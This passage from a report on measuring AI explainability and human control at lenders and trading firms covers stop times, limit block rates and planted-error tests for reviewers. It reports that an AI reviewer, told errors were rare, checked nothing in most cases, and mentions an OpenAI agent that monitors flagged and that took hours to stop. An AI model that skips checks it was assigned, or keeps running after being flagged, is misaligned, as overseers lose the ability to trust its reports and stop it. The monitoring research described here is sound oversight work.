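The minimums also vary. The same developer described a bank in Asia that used a black-box model to offer credit cards to people with little credit history, and expanded its card base by 40%. Two employees of another bank said European authorities do not allow such models to make decisions.

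The rankings are weak evidence of how firms choose. Some participants ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, and Evite and colleagues did not analyse the rankings statistically. A stronger test would ask people to choose between pairs of models, for example one that earns $100,000 more a year and another that lets staff explain more of its refusals. If people reject every model below some level of explainability, however profitable it is, that level is a true minimum.

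A firm could measure explainability by showing staff 100 refused applications, asking how each decision would change if one fact were different, and checking their answers against the model. This would measure how well staff understand the model's behaviour, while a survey would measure only how clear they find its explanations.

### Measuring control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and treats how to evaluate it as an open problem. Serious failures are rare, so a firm can't evaluate oversight simply by counting them. It has to measure things that should make failures less likely or less severe.

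One such measure is the time it takes to stop a system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides this time into the delays before an alert, before someone reviews the alert, and before they fix the problem. In an incident at the AI developer OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an AI agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. At Citigroup, the trader took 11 minutes to notice the mistake and three more to cancel the order. OpenAI mainly needed to act faster after the alert, while Citigroup needed to notice the problem sooner.

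A trading firm should also record how much money moves before the system stops. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in those 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. A firm could run timed drills to measure how long a stop takes before a real incident occurs.

A firm can also measure the share of harmful actions that a limit blocks. This share depends on whether the firm counts orders or their value. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped only 17% of the stock orders in the mistaken basket by number, but 56% by value. The firm must also count the genuine orders that the limit blocks.

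The closest equivalent for human reviewers is the share of planted errors they catch. US airport screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review alerts from AI monitors at leading AI companies. A lender could plant files with a wrong income or a missing debt, and remove them before they affected a real customer.

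The results would depend on how much time reviewers had and how many errors they expected. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked draft figures against company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. When it learned that only 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases. People may behave differently, but these results are another reason to test reviewers at their normal workload and with a realistic share of errors. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers may also be more careful if they suspect a test.

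| Measure | What supports it so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the system | Records of real incidents | Whether results in drills predict smaller losses |
| Share of harmful orders blocked | Citigroup's mistaken basket | How a limit performs on other kinds of mistake |
| Share of planted errors caught | Use in airports and laboratories | Whether loan reviewers who score well also catch real errors |

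A firm could then judge control and transparency alongside profit. Suppose a lender requires any system to catch at least 60% of planted errors, stop within five minutes and let staff explain 85% of refusals correctly. It tests three designs:

| Design | Annual profit | Planted errors caught | Time to stop | Refusals explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with automatic checks | $10.0m | 40% | 45 minutes | 60% |
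| Direction rules and a hard limit added | $9.9m | 70% | 1 minute | 90% |
| Review of every refusal also added | $9.6m | 80% | 1 minute | 95% |

The first design fails all three minimums, so the lender chooses the second, which earns more than the third. If the lender raised the minimum share of planted errors caught to 75%, it would have to choose the third design and give up $300,000 a year. Its managers could then decide whether catching another 10 of every 100 planted errors and explaining a few more refusals were worth that much.
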